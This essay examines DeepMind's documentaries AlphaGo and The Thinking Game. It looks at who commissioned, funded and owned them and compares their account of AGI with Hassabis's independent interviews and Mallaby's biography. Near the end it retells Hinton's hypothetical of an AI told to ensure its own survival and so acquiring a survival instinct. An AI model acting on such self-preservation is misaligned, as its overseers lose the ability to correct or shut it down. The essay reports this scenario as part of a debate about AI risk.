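# AlphaGo (2017) and The Thinking Game (2024) as records of DeepMind's account of AGI

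## What are the two films, and what story does each tell?

*AlphaGo* (2017) and *The Thinking Game* (2024) are feature documentaries by the American director Greg Kohs about DeepMind, an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. The earlier film builds up to one week in March 2016, when a DeepMind program played a champion at the board game Go. The later one combines a biography of Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory, with the story of its attempt to solve a fifty-year-old biology problem about proteins. DeepMind cooperated with both. Few outsiders visit the laboratory, so the public has seen inside it largely through Kohs's films. By January 2026, *The Thinking Game* had close to 300 million views on YouTube, according to The Express Tribune's *Inside the AI lab that made history* (2026), which retells a report by Ben Cohen in The Wall Street Journal. That figure doesn't show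 how many people watched to the end, but even a small share of it would be a large audience for a documentary on this subject.

### DeepMind and Demis Hassabis

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010, and Google bought it in 2014, according to Gizmodo. Hassabis had met Legg when both were postdoctoral researchers at University College London, and he knew Suleyman through family. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an AI system able to do any cognitive task a person can. Most AI programs at the time did one thing, such as playing chess or labelling photographs. Hassabis summarizes the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. On Google Arts & Culture, Google's online museum site, he described it as building systems that "can learn to solve any complex problem without being taught how".

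People use the term AGI loosely, including in publicity for the later film. The distributor's synopsis, The Film Collaborative's *The Thinking Game*, describes the goal as AI that equals or beats human abilities "on a wide range of tasks". That is an easier target than AI that can do anything a person can do. A system that wrote good software and proved theorems could fit the distributor's description even if it failed at some ordinary kind of mental work.

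Hassabis was chief executive of DeepMind for sixteen years. In April 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other large AI research group. In *Google DeepMind*, a staff announcement published with Hassabis, Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, wrote that Hassabis would lead the combined unit and that its research would help power Google's next products. Hassabis stepped down as chief executive on 5 August 2026. He and Pichai told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and would go on leading Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Koray Kavukcuoglu, until then the chief technology officer, took over the daily running as a senior vice president under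 Pichai, without the title of chief executive.

Hassabis explained that AGI felt "close at hand" and that he wanted time for the big picture. Nolan reported the news alongside a flagship model's months-long delay and a string of senior departures. John Jumper, a central figure in *The Thinking Game*, was among those who left, joining the rival laboratory Anthropic. Both films show Hassabis in a post he no longer holds, leading a team that has since partly dispersed.

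### *AlphaGo*

Go is a Chinese board game, between 2,500 and 3,000 years old, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid and each tries to surround more territory than the other. The rules are simple, but the board allows more arrangements than there are atoms in the universe, so a computer cannot win by checking them all. Digital Trends noted when the film came out that computer scientists and Go champions had expected machines to need at least another decade to master the game.

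DeepMind's program, also called AlphaGo, learned which moves were worth considering. The engineers first trained a neural network on human games to predict strong players' moves, then had the program play against itself repeatedly, reinforcing moves that led to wins. During a match, it searched ahead along the more promising lines and estimated its chances of winning in each.

Kohs's *AlphaGo* is a 90-minute film, in English and Korean, about DeepMind's Go program. It had its world premiere at the Tribeca Film Festival in New York on 21 April 2017, and opened in cinemas in New York that September and in Los Angeles in October. It was later on Netflix and is now free on YouTube. According to the production company's synopsis (Moxie Pictures, *AlphaGo*), the film goes from Oxford to the backstreets of Bordeaux, DeepMind's offices in London, and finally Seoul. It includes Bordeaux because of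 Fan Hui, the European champion, whom the program had beaten five games to nil in October 2015. In Seoul, the program played Lee Sedol, a South Korean professional, for a prize of a million dollars and won by four games to one. The festival's programmer called Lee the world's most elite Go champion (Hollander 2017, *AlphaGo*).

Before the match, Lee told the camera that he expected to win five games to nil, or perhaps four to one. The engineers were worried because they had found a bug that could lead the program to very bad decisions, and Inverse reported from the premiere that they had run out of time to fix it. Audiences in 2017 could easily have known the result already, and much of the film's tension comes from watching people who don't know it yet.

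The best-known scene is from the second game. Lee is out on a terrace, smoking, when the program plays its 37th move, which is so odd that it draws gasps. Kohs then cuts to the room where the DeepMind team is following the game. The engineers explain that the program had estimated a one in ten thousand chance of a human playing there, but played there anyway. The American Go Association (2017) described this sequence in its report of the premiere. Both halves of the program's training help explain the move, because it had learned from human games that people do not make such a move, and from games against itself how to judge whether the move was good. Lee lost the first three games, won the fourth with a surprising move of his own, and resigned the fifth.

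The American Go Association considered the people, more than the machine, the stars of the film. Hassabis, Fan Hui and David Silver, one of AlphaGo's main developers, came to the first screening, where Silver told the audience that "we can use AI to win at other things".

### *The Thinking Game*

The most prominent of those other things was protein structure. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and that shape strongly affects what the protein does in the body. Finding the shape by experiment is slow and laborious. DeepMind's AlphaFold learned from structures that biologists had already worked out, and it predicts a new protein's shape from its amino acid sequence.

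Kohs directed and shot the second film, as he had the first, and Gary Krieg again produced. Tribeca Film Festival's *The Thinking Game* page lists a running time of 83 minutes and a first screening on 7 June 2024. Paid streaming began on 7 February 2025, and the film opened in British cinemas on 21 March. On 25 November 2025, Google released it free on Google DeepMind's YouTube channel to mark five years since AlphaFold's success, and it found its vast audience there. The film follows Hassabis from chess prodigy to games programmer, neuroscientist and then head of DeepMind, leading up to the moment when his AlphaFold team learns that it has solved the protein problem.

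Kohs tells Hassabis's life out of order. He begins with the recent alarm and excitement about AI, then goes back to the founding of DeepMind and its first experiments, in which a program learned to play old Atari video games such as Pong and Breakout by trial and error. The film covers the match with Lee again, as one episode among several, and then the 2017 match against the Chinese champion Ke Jie, which took place a month after *AlphaGo* premiered. Chinese authorities cut the broadcast of that match. The film then turns to Hassabis's childhood. He played chess from the age of four, and a gruelling tournament at about twelve left him wondering whether so much brainpower ought to go into a game. At 17 he was helping to write *Theme Park*, a hit computer game in which the visitors to an amusement park made simple decisions of their own. The film's title comes from a 1986 BBC interview in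 which the nine-year-old Hassabis calls chess "a good thinking game".

The second half is mainly about CASP, a contest held every two years in which research groups predict the shapes of proteins whose structures the organisers have not yet made public. DeepMind won in 2018, with the most accurate prediction for 25 of 43 proteins, but the predictions were still too rough for biologists to rely on. On screen, a member of the team says, more or less, that they were the best in the world at something the world was bad at. AlphaFold's median score in the hardest category that year was under 60 out of 100. A rebuilt version reached 87 in the same category in 2020, and the organisers declared the problem essentially solved. Hassabis then casually suggests running the system on every known protein sequence and giving the results away. DeepMind later released about 200 million predicted structures.

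Hassabis and Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work. The announcement came four months after the Tribeca premiere, but Kohs had been hoping for that ending since about 2018. He told Ain't It Cool News, in *THE THINKING GAME Streams this Friday*, that early in the filming his crew pinned up a card with a doodle of a medal. They code-named it "ABBA" to avoid jinxing the prize, and when Hassabis asked what it was, they told him only the code name. Krieg, however, recalled that on the first day with the AlphaFold team, nobody expected a Nobel and the problem looked insurmountable.

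The card is a minor detail, but it affects how to watch the film. Kohs said DeepMind was pursuing many lines of research while he was there. He built his story around the one that succeeded, and viewers learn much less about the rest.

### Who made the record, for whom and when

Both films are authorised documentaries, made with the consent and cooperation of their subject, who decides which people, places and meetings closed to outsiders the crew may film. Kohs had unusually wide access. He told Ain't It Cool News that the crew had "full access to the lab, anywhere we wanted to go", on condition that they did not pass on to one team what they had heard from another.

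Having access to a subject does not guarantee a director final cut, the right to decide what the finished film contains. A director who can film anywhere in a building may still have to remove a scene if the owner objects. Kohs's freedom to roam therefore does not establish who had final cut on either film. The credits printed by the festival list directors, producers and editors, but not who had final cut.

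A film's subject can also shape it by giving advice. Krieg recalled Hassabis telling the film-makers early on to "focus on why we're doing it, not how we're doing it". They liked the idea because it suited a story about people. They also cut back the science because test audiences could not follow the early cuts, so DeepMind's influence may not be the only reason for the film's thin technical content.

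Because of complications like these, historians ask who made a record, for whom and when, before they ask what is in it. Suppose a ship's captain describes the same storm twice, first in that night's log for the shipowner and then in his memoirs twenty years later. The two accounts may both be true, but he wrote them for different readers and had different things to lose. Someone who knows this can guess where each account probably leaves things out.

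Kohs is an independent director, but he and Krieg came to DeepMind through work for Google, and Google reportedly paid for *The Thinking Game* and holds the copyright. He made both films for the general public, though Google chose the date when most people could first watch *The Thinking Game* for free. The film's release date is a poor guide to when its scenes were shot, because Kohs and Krieg filmed it from 2018 to 2024, according to The Express Tribune. When they started, few people outside the field gave AGI much thought, but by the end governments were holding summits about it. Over the same period, DeepMind went from a semi-detached laboratory to the part of Google responsible for its main AI models. A remark from early in the filming can appear next to one from the end, and a viewer may think they come from the same conversation.

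Knowing where a film comes from doesn't settle whether it is accurate, however. In the spring of 2017, before *AlphaGo* had been shown in public, HanCinema's *Documentary About Go Champ Lee Se-dol to Premiere at Tribeca* dismissed it as "essentially an extended promo". The suspicion was reasonable, since the film's hero was DeepMind's own program, but checking the film's accuracy requires comparing it with a source DeepMind did not make.

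Such a comparison is possible for Hassabis because, over the same years, he talked about AGI to journalists and broadcasters who wrote their own questions and did their own editing. The difference is one of substance if he told them something about AGI's nature, timing or dangers that contradicts what he says on film, and one of emphasis if he told them the same things but the films give more time to the cures and less to the dangers. Omissions are harder to classify. An attentive viewer can still notice a danger that gets ten seconds on screen and half an hour in an interview, but Kohs's audience can't learn from the films about a danger they leave out, and at that point a difference of emphasis starts to become one of substance. Did the films change the substance of what Hassabis said about AGI, or only its emphasis?

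## Who asked for the films, who paid for them and who owns them?

Hassabis asked for a camera crew before anyone planned a documentary. As the match with Lee Sedol approached, he contacted Google Creative Lab, Google's in-house agency, which makes short films and other publicity. Krieg, who worked there at the time, told Ain't It Cool News that Hassabis wanted to know whether the Lab could send anyone to Seoul to record the event. The Lab sent Kohs because he had worked for it before and people there trusted him.

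When Google's people sent Kohs to film AlphaGo's million-dollar match in 2016, he had been making advertisements for Google for at least three years. LBB's *Greg Kohs Joins Backyard* (2013), a notice in the advertising trade press, listed Google first among the companies for which he had made commercials and web films. A similar notice, shots' *Filmmaker Greg Kohs Scores a Touchdown at Backyard*, described one of these, "Perfection", about a Louisiana schoolteacher who studies baseball hoping to win a million dollars by pitching a perfect game in a video game.

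### How a recording job became *AlphaGo*

According to Krieg, the crew decided to go to London in the weeks before the match to film "code lock", the point when the engineers had to stop changing the program. By the second day in Seoul, they knew they had a feature film.

Josh Rosen, another of the three producers, remembered a slightly different beginning. He was a creative lead at Google Creative Lab, where part of his job was making short videos about how people use Google's technology. In *Go Time* (2019), a profile in his old university's *Colgate Magazine*, the project starts when Rosen and the Lab are invited to London to see what DeepMind is doing. Kohs and the production company Moxie Pictures join later, once there is clearly a big story to tell. In Krieg's account, Kohs is on the job from the start. Perhaps Kohs went to Seoul as a hired cameraman and Moxie joined when the footage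 turned into a film, but neither producer said so.

They agree that DeepMind approached the Lab and that nobody initially planned a feature film. Rosen said they had set out "to just document it for research purposes".

He also outlined the story, worked with the editor and directed the graphics and music sequences, according to an alumni magazine. The magazine has reason to play up a graduate's part in a successful film, but even a more modest account would have a Google employee involved in the editing. Kohs directed the film, but someone whose job was to make Google's technology interesting to the public helped structure its story.

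It is unclear who paid for all this. Moxie Pictures credits itself as the production company, the firm that hires the crew and runs the shoot, and lists Dan Levinson and Robert Fernandez as executive producers. It may have spent its own money or a client's, and the published credits name no financier. Google presumably bore some of the cost, if only in Rosen's working hours. Google may have paid for everything, but no public document or interview establishes that.

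The film's distribution doesn't settle who owned it either. When *AlphaGo* opened at Tribeca, a New York sales agent called Submarine was handling the rights in the United States and abroad, according to Hollander's festival page. A sales agent looks for distributors to buy a finished film, and Submarine evidently found Netflix, because the Tribeca festival billed *AlphaGo* as a Netflix release when it showed the film again in 2024. That looks like the sale of an ordinary independent documentary, but by March 2020 the whole film was free on YouTube, and The Loop's *AlphaGo full documentary movie* (2020) pointed readers to it there, with a description by DeepMind. Google may have owned the film all along, or DeepMind may have cleared the online rights with whoever did.

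The advertising industry treated the match itself as a campaign. *Google DeepMind AlphaGo*, an entry in the archive of the Cannes Lions, the industry's best-known awards, records a Grand Prix and lists 280 million viewers and 35,000 news articles. Rosen's profile puts the live audience at about 80 million, so these figures are rough. The prize was for the program and the match, not Kohs's film. Still, Kohs was filming an event that was partly publicity, however seriously the engineers took the science.

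### The crew's promotional work for DeepMind

Between the two documentaries, DeepMind hired some of the same people to make a promotional film about AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned chess by playing against itself, without human games. Across the Pond, the London agency that made the film, wrote in *AlphaZero* that DeepMind had asked for one "to showcase this leap forward in AI". Kohs directed and operated the camera, Krieg produced, and Steve Sander edited. Tom Dore was the agency's head of production.

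The credits that The Film Collaborative published for *The Thinking Game* list all four people again. Kohs, Krieg and Sander have the same roles as before, and Dore is an executive producer. Cindy Lee had edited *AlphaGo*, but the second documentary had a different editor, who had already edited a promotional film for DeepMind.

Dore links the documentary to Across the Pond, though the Vancouver film festival's programme listed a different firm, Cityspeak Films. Robert Waddilove, a former creative director at Across the Pond, wrote that the agency began as a two-person production company working inside Google. It grew to about fifty people in London, San Francisco and Singapore, with Google and YouTube among its clients. Jim de Zoete, who later ran its creative work, named DeepMind among the brands he had worked on.

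None of this was secret or improper. Documentary directors often make commercials for income, and a crew that has already worked in a laboratory is an obvious choice to rehire. Kohs's publicity, reprinted in the film-trailer profile *Greg Kohs*, lists his "branded content, commercial and film work" together (branded content is film that a company pays for and audiences watch as entertainment). But most newspapers would not let a reporter both write a company's advertisements and cover the company, because the reporter would have a customer to keep happy. Kohs and Krieg were in that position with DeepMind, and viewers who know only that an award-winning documentary maker directed *The Thinking Game* could not guess that he was.

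### Google's money and Google's copyright

The ownership of *The Thinking Game* is better documented, though at second hand. Google funded the production and retains the copyright, according to The Express Tribune's summary of Ben Cohen's article in The Wall Street Journal. The contract and the budget are not public. Google released the entire film for free on its own YouTube channel, on an anniversary it chose, which is consistent with the report.

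Copyright in a film is the right to decide who may copy, show or adapt it. Under American law, a company that commissions a film can own the copyright from the outset if both sides agree in writing, and the director then has only the rights that the contract grants. So the owner can usually keep the film from the public, even if it has promised not to touch the editing. Google's copyright therefore gave it a strong position in any disagreement with Kohs, though neither he nor Krieg mentioned one in the interview about the release.

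Jonathan Fildes is the other executive producer, alongside Dore. An executive producer often represents whoever is paying, so knowing Fildes's employer might clarify Google's part. If he worked for DeepMind or Google, one of the film's executive producers worked for its subject. The AlphaZero film makes Dore's connection to Across the Pond clear, but the credits don't give Fildes's employer.

### What Hassabis wanted, and what he allowed

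Hassabis seems to have seen the filming as a historical record. In Cohen's account, as retold by The Express Tribune, he asked Kohs how to document a scientific turning point comparable to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. The newspaper dates the conversation to nearly ten years before January 2026, which would be around the time of the Go match. Interest in AI was then mostly limited to researchers, and few companies would have compared their work to the bomb in an advertisement.

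The question is good evidence that Hassabis wanted a lasting record and already believed his laboratory's work would deserve one, but it is weaker evidence that the films are independent. The Manhattan Project's own staff filmed the first atomic test, and officials decided what the public would see of it. A laboratory that commissions its own history must similarly choose which footage to show, even when its motives are good.

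The Express Tribune wrote that DeepMind gave Kohs access to secure areas of its London headquarters that it hid even from some of its staff. He did much of his filming during Hassabis's commutes and in Hassabis's home, where he often filmed between ten in the evening and four in the morning. He could draw on ten years at NFL Films, the American football league's film company, where he ran a "weasel cam", roaming the stadium for emotional moments away from the play. According to the newspaper, Hassabis trusted Kohs's instinct for such moments more than he wanted a corporate message.

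The main restriction Kohs has described was on carrying news between research teams. He called the work "all very confidential". The rule protected DeepMind's unpublished research and was probably a condition of his access. Kohs's hard drives held a team's secrets years before the team announced its results, so someone presumably had to check the finished film for anything still confidential. Whoever did that also had a chance to object to other things.

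Kohs also depended on the scientists to understand what he was filming. He told Ain't It Cool News that he was "clueless on so much of this", and would look up terms in his hotel room or reread the transcript of a meeting to work out what people had said. His favourite request in interviews was for an explanation fit for a five-year-old. This produced clear answers, and Kohs said the researchers worked hard to help. But it made it hard to catch an expert overstating a result, because the interviewer had to take the simple version on trust. Hassabis's advice to concentrate on why the laboratory did its work, and leave out how, added to this difficulty. Viewers heard less about methods, which outside specialists could have checked, and more about purposes, which DeepMind's people could describe as they liked.

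The six-year arrangement also gave Kohs a reason to stay on good terms with DeepMind, as any film crew that depends on continued access would have. That access could have ended in any of those years, and a director who has shot half a film has a lot to lose. Kohs could have felt this pressure without receiving any instructions.

### Who had final cut?

It is not known who had final cut on either film. Kohs, Krieg and Rosen all talked about the making of the films, and some of what they said is relevant, but none of them said who approved the finished versions.

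Rosen's work with the editor is the best clue to Google's influence on *AlphaGo*. Google didn't need a contractual right to see the finished film if one of its employees was helping to put it together. Such influence from inside the production could have been entirely friendly.

Hassabis asked about the "ABBA" card on the bulletin board where the film-makers were planning *The Thinking Game*, so the crew evidently did some of its planning where he could see it. That doesn't mean he changed the plan, let alone approved a cut.

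Given the copyright and the money, Google probably had the last word on *The Thinking Game* but seldom needed to use it. Krieg found Hassabis's advice attractive, and Kohs came to the project through people who already trusted him. Google would have had less need for a veto if it and Kohs wanted the same film. This is an inference. A contract giving Kohs final cut would show that Google did not have the last word, while an account from Sander or Fildes of scenes that Google asked them to remove would suggest that it intervened more often.

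### From festivals to 300 million views

Both films premiered at Tribeca and then played at other festivals. *AlphaGo* was shown in London and Copenhagen and won best documentary in Denver, according to Film Platform. *The Thinking Game* was shown in Vancouver. Its paid streaming release was on Amazon, iTunes and Google, and the British Board of Film Classification lists Dartmouth Films as its distributor for British cinemas. For nearly eighteen months after its premiere, *The Thinking Game* was a small documentary that people had to pay to see.

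Google released *The Thinking Game* for free in November 2025, writing in its notice that the film takes viewers "into the heart of our AI lab". Hassabis recommended it for the holidays in a post announcing that it had passed 200 million views in four weeks. Benzinga's *Ivanka Trump Congratulates Google DeepMind CEO* (2025) covered the post because Ivanka Trump, a former presidential adviser, had shared it and added her own praise.

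These numbers look odd. Two hundred million views in four weeks is about seven million a day. The Express Tribune reported a total close to 300 million on 19 January 2026, and Marcus Chen, an executive at the video company FindTube.ai, listed 301.9 million on 17 February. The count had barely moved in a month, after growing by millions a day through December. Chen's listing also showed 189,405 likes, or about one for every 1,600 views, while popular YouTube videos commonly get at least one for every few hundred.

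Paid promotion could produce this pattern. YouTube sells skippable advertisements, and a video shown as one can gain a public view when someone lets it run for long enough. The extra views stop when the advertising stops, and people who see a film as an advertisement seldom click "like". People at Across the Pond knew this business well. Waddilove boasted that one Google film had more than 300,000 views in its first week "without any media spend", a distinction that matters only if others do pay for promotion. Google also owns YouTube, so it could have promoted the film there without buying advertisements.

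The same pattern has innocent explanations. Many people watch YouTube on a television, where few press a button, and the site may have started the film automatically after another video. Holiday viewing also falls once the holidays end. There is no public evidence of an advertising campaign for the film, and Google has not said how many of the views came from paid placement. The count is therefore a fair measure of how often YouTube played the film but a poor measure of how many people chose to watch it, so it would be unsafe to say that hundreds of millions have absorbed its account of AGI.

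### Are they advertisements?

Several critics have found the films promotional, or nearly so. Leslie Felperin, reviewing *The Thinking Game* for The Guardian in March 2025, used the phrase "corporate video". The Georgia Straight's *AlphaGo a gripping, if superficial account of human against A.I* (2017) had made a similar complaint about the first film, recommending it as a story but finding it "a little too much in awe" of the technology. It noted that the film quotes the chess champion Garry Kasparov on how well a good human and a machine work together, but doesn't consider who built the machine. The critic for Next Best Picture asked of the second film where the itch to create such algorithms comes from, and who had said they were necessary. These critics accepted what the films showed but objected that nobody in them raised such questions.

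When the film was released for free, commenters on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, were less polite, calling it propaganda and a "puff piece", according to a copy of the discussion on frontpage. One defended Kohs as a real film-maker who doesn't work for Google, but conceded that Google might well have paid him. Another thought the film advertised Hassabis rather than the company. The most concrete complaint was about a demonstration of an AI assistant. Near the start of the film, a woman points her phone's camera at various things and asks the assistant about them, and towards the end it suggests a chess opening to Hassabis. One commenter found the second scene "cheesy and misleading" and thought the film should have stopped at AlphaFold's success. The demonstration is the part of the film that most resembles a commercial, since it shows a kind of product that Google sells working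 well and doesn't show any competing products.

The Express Tribune admitted that the film is "undeniably flattering" but held that critics who call it advertising "miss the point", because it shows the doubts and obsessions of people whose work is normally hidden. *Ancient Chinese board game treated with NFL-like drama and intrigue* (2017), a Los Angeles Times review, had praised *AlphaGo* for similar reasons, calling it lively and compelling and its human subjects engaging. An advertisement would have little need to show Lee Sedol's distress or the AlphaFold team's long failure to make progress. Kohs recalled filming "more head-scratching" than anything else.

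The charge that *The Thinking Game* is an advertisement is largely right as a description of the film's origins. A company paid for a film about itself, kept the copyright, and released it on its own channel, and the crew had made promotional work for the same laboratory. People who would call such a film about an oil company an advertisement should be willing to use the word here. The case is weaker for *AlphaGo*, because it is not known who paid for the film and it was offered for sale through a sales agent, though Google's staff helped to make it.

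Google's funding doesn't by itself mean the footage is false. Google could not change the score in Seoul, which the world was watching, or the results of the protein contest, which other scientists ran. When an event had outside witnesses, viewers can check the film against their accounts, whoever paid for it. The closed meetings are harder to check, because the only outside record of them is what Kohs filmed, and Google owned the film he made.

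Viewers interpreted the scene in which Hassabis proposes giving away the protein structures in different ways. One, quoted in the Hacker News discussion, had watched it more than ten times and was moved that he showed no worry about profits. A commenter thought the team had already decided to give the structures away and was only choosing between releasing them all together and answering requests one at a time. Another commenter, who had once competed in the protein contest, suggested that the predictions had little commercial value and that releasing them improved Hassabis's chances of a Nobel Prize. The scene is 25 seconds of real footage, and the unused film from that meeting, if it survives, might show which interpretation was closest to the truth.

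## How much freer were Hassabis's interviews than the films?

Hassabis gave interviews throughout the years Kohs filmed him, and some were no more independent than the films. Google DeepMind makes its own podcast, and a Google executive has interviewed him for a scholarly journal. To tell these apart from outside interviews, it helps to ask of any record who started it, who chose the questions, who edited it, who owns it, and whether its subject could have blocked its release.

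Whoever starts a record usually picks the occasion, and people seldom volunteer for an interview when things are going badly. The interviewer decides which subjects come up. An editor can remove a poor answer, or the question that made it look poor. The owner can take the record down or withhold the unused material. The power to stop publication probably matters most, because it gives the person being interviewed or filmed influence over the other decisions. An editor who knows that this person could block the release has a reason to cut whatever might annoy him before he complains.

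### Two interviews from inside Google

Hannah Fry, who presents DeepMind's podcast, is a mathematician and regular BBC host with a reputation of her own. But the credits on the series page, Google DeepMind's *The Podcast*, end with "Commissioned by Google DeepMind" and name one person, Emma Yousif, as both commissioner and producer, so DeepMind was apparently part of the production team. Even if Fry could ask whatever she liked, DeepMind would still decide what to release. If a subject never comes up, a listener can't tell whether Fry didn't raise it or someone cut it. Kohs was in much the same position, as a respected outsider making something that his subject's parent company would own.

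Hassabis and Manyika's *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026) is easier to mistake for an outside interview because it appeared in *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, a learned society independent of Google. But James Manyika, who asked the questions, is a senior vice president at Google's parent company, and the journal names both men as authors. An interviewee who is also an author normally approves the text before publication.

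Manyika asked mostly about science. Hassabis said a problem suits AI if it has a vast number of possible solutions, enough data or a good enough simulator for a system to learn which of them are plausible, and a clear measure of success. He thought current systems lacked true creativity and consistency. As one test for AGI, he suggested training a system only on what people knew in 1910 and seeing whether it came up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He gave these scholarly readers the kind of detail he had advised Kohs's crew to leave out, so an interview can be informative even when a company controls it.

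The conversation includes much less discussion of danger. Manyika asked what it meant to use AI responsibly in science, adding, "I know you care deeply about this." Hassabis said he preferred the scientific method to a "hacker mentality of building first and asking questions later". A reporter might have asked whether Google had followed that method while racing OpenAI to improve its chatbots. Manyika asked about the benefits to humanity, but not about catastrophe, competition between laboratories or regulation.

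### The five tests applied

The entries for the three outside forms describe normal practice, which particular hosts and editors may depart from.

| Record | Who starts it? | Who chooses the questions? | Who edits it? | Who owns it? | Can Hassabis or Google stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Thinking Game* | Probably Hassabis, with Kohs | Kohs | Kohs and his editor; final cut unknown | Google, reportedly | Google probably can |
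| Google DeepMind's podcast | Google DeepMind | Fry and the producers | The commissioned team | Presumably Google | Yes |
| Hassabis and Manyika in *Daedalus* | Manyika or the journal | Manyika | The two authors and the journal | The authors or the Academy | Probably, before printing |
| Long independent podcast | The host or a press office | The host | The host | The host | No |
| Newspaper interview | The reporter or a press office | The reporter | The newspaper | The newspaper | No |
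| Live panel | The organiser | The chair, sometimes the audience | Nobody, while it is happening | The organiser | No |

The outside interviews were much freer than the films once Hassabis had spoken, because someone else owned the result and he normally couldn't withdraw it. The notice at the foot of *Sebastian Mallaby, Biographer of Demis Hassabis* (2026), a transcript from Tim Ferriss's popular American podcast, is typical. Ferriss claims copyright in everything on the show and lets other media quote up to 500 words. The guest has no veto. Before he speaks, though, Hassabis has nearly as much control over an outside interview as he had over Kohs's filming.

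### What an outside interview leaves to the speaker

Hassabis is a practised speaker, and he gave nearly the same answer in two settings. In the *Daedalus* conversation with Manyika, he hoped that by 2050 the field would have "safely stewarded AGI into the world for the benefit of all humanity". In April 2026 he spoke at a sold-out, thousand-seat venue in London. Ahmed (2026), in *Forget the chatbot wars*, a Fortune newsletter, quoted him there on the importance of "getting AGI safely over the line for humanity". He may well mean it, since people repeat what they believe, but the second remark does little to confirm the first. His other comments in London are more useful. He described a "gnawing feeling" that safety mattered much more than the commercial race, and he admitted that in the present state of world politics the job would be "very hard". Manyika's questions had not led him to either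 point.

Press officers choose which interview requests to accept and how long each reporter gets. Hindustan Times' *Demis Hassabis has a plan to harness AI safely* (2026) advertises an "exclusive interview" in which Hassabis "sets out his vision". He can grant an exclusive to one outlet and pass over another with harder questions. He also has some control over timing. The interview appeared on 17 July 2026, nineteen days before he stepped down as chief executive. If he already knew he was leaving and the reporter didn't, he could describe his plans without having to explain his departure.

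Some hosts are also so sympathetic that a guest who can choose them has little need to control the editing. Ferriss interviewed Sebastian Mallaby, who had just published a biography of Hassabis, and began by applauding Mallaby's earlier books. He later argued that Hassabis had been absolutely right to sell DeepMind to Google, and wondered aloud whether he had once held a small stake in the laboratory through Founders Fund, a venture capital firm that backed it early on. Ferriss was open about all of this, and none of it is sinister.

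Hosts and reporters also usually want the guest to come back. A podcaster with a single interview has less to lose than Kohs had, but one who hopes to interview the head of every AI laboratory has to consider how the others will react to a tough interview with the first.

### What live questions and extra time add

A prepared answer usually covers the first question on a subject, but it may not cover a follow-up about what the answer meant or how it fits with something the speaker said earlier. Kohs may have asked such follow-ups for hours, but viewers of a finished film mostly see the replies he kept. In an unedited recording, they can also hear the questions and any pauses or changes of subject.

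An event on Mallaby's own publicity tour shows how limited time can leave an answer incomplete. David Rubenstein, who chairs the board of the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where Mallaby works, asked him how AI could destroy the world. Mallaby described misuse and then turned to loss of control. He said that for a couple of years he wasn't worried, because clever machines would have no incentive to harm people, but Rubenstein moved on to OpenAI before he could finish. Much later, a man in the audience pointed out the interruption and invited him to continue, but also asked about AI in current wars, and Mallaby answered that question instead. The transcript, Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, therefore includes the reassuring part of his opinion but not the rest.

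Mallaby gave Ferriss the full account. He had changed his mind in the Toronto kitchen of Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks. Hinton asked him to imagine owning a powerful AI that a Russian or Chinese system might attack. A human would be too slow to respond, so the owner would tell the AI to watch for attacks, fight back if necessary and make sure it survived. That would give the AI a survival instinct. Mallaby now thinks a catastrophe is unlikely but possible. Someone who knew only the shorter event could reasonably take him for an optimist about loss of control.

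Most people, however, never hear a full interview. Ahmed reduced an hour with Hassabis to three takeaways, one of them about schools. A journalist rather than Google chose the takeaways, which is an improvement on an in-house interview, but Fortune's readers still had to rely on somebody's editing.

A live audience also offers little protection against a very good talker. Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that colleagues at Elixir, the games company Hassabis ran in his twenties, called him "the Jedi". When his demonstration crashed at the industry's biggest festival, he told such a good story that he got the funding anyway. People in the room are most exposed to that talent, while a reader with a transcript can go back over an answer later and notice problems that the story obscured.

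### Mallaby's biography

Mallaby (2026) had far more of Hassabis's time for *The infinity machine* than any podcaster did. He proposed the book in early November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and persuaded Hassabis to give him a lot of access. They met in parks and pubs for about two hours at a time, and Mallaby stopped counting after thirty hours. He also interviewed about a hundred other people. They included Hassabis's estranged cofounder, his rivals and senior academics who now fear for human survival, according to Software Engineering Daily's *Demis Hassabis and the Race to Build AI with Sebastian Mallaby* (2026).

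Mallaby told Rubenstein that Hassabis had seen the book in advance and was "reasonably happy". Mallaby says he tells his subjects that the book is independent and that they are welcome to comment, but that he is "not promising to change a comma". A long and frank argument then follows. He first used this arrangement with Alan Greenspan, the former head of the Federal Reserve, who found the result accurate though not always positive.

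On the five tests this looks like an outside record. Mallaby started it, asked the questions and wrote the text, Penguin published it, and Hassabis had no veto. There is some evidence that these terms held. The book includes a whole chapter on Hassabis's lengthy attempts to get DeepMind out of Google, even though Mallaby said Hassabis disliked the chapter. That is better evidence of independence than an author's assurance. Mallaby hasn't said what else they argued about, or whether he changed anything as a result.

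The book is nevertheless an intermediate case. Hassabis could not have stopped its publication, but he could have ended the interviews, and an author partway through them would want more. Penguin Random House (2026) advertises the book's "unprecedented access". Beauhurst's *Book review* (2026), from a British company-data firm, suggests that this access "and the conditions attached" might explain why parts of Hassabis remain a mystery, especially his family life, but it doesn't specify the conditions. Mallaby mentioned basic facts about the family at the council's event, so he may simply have respected the family's privacy, as many biographers would.

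Hassabis also influenced how Mallaby saw him. Before their second meeting, a dinner, he told Mallaby to read two books, one of them *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy who saves humanity from an alien invasion. Mallaby wondered whether Hassabis saw himself that way and, if so, whether he would admit it to his biographer. At dinner Hassabis told him that he did. Ferriss agreed with Mallaby that this was "wild". A press officer would try to prevent such a disclosure, but Hassabis had planned it and assigned the reading beforehand, which makes it hard to separate his candour from his preparation.

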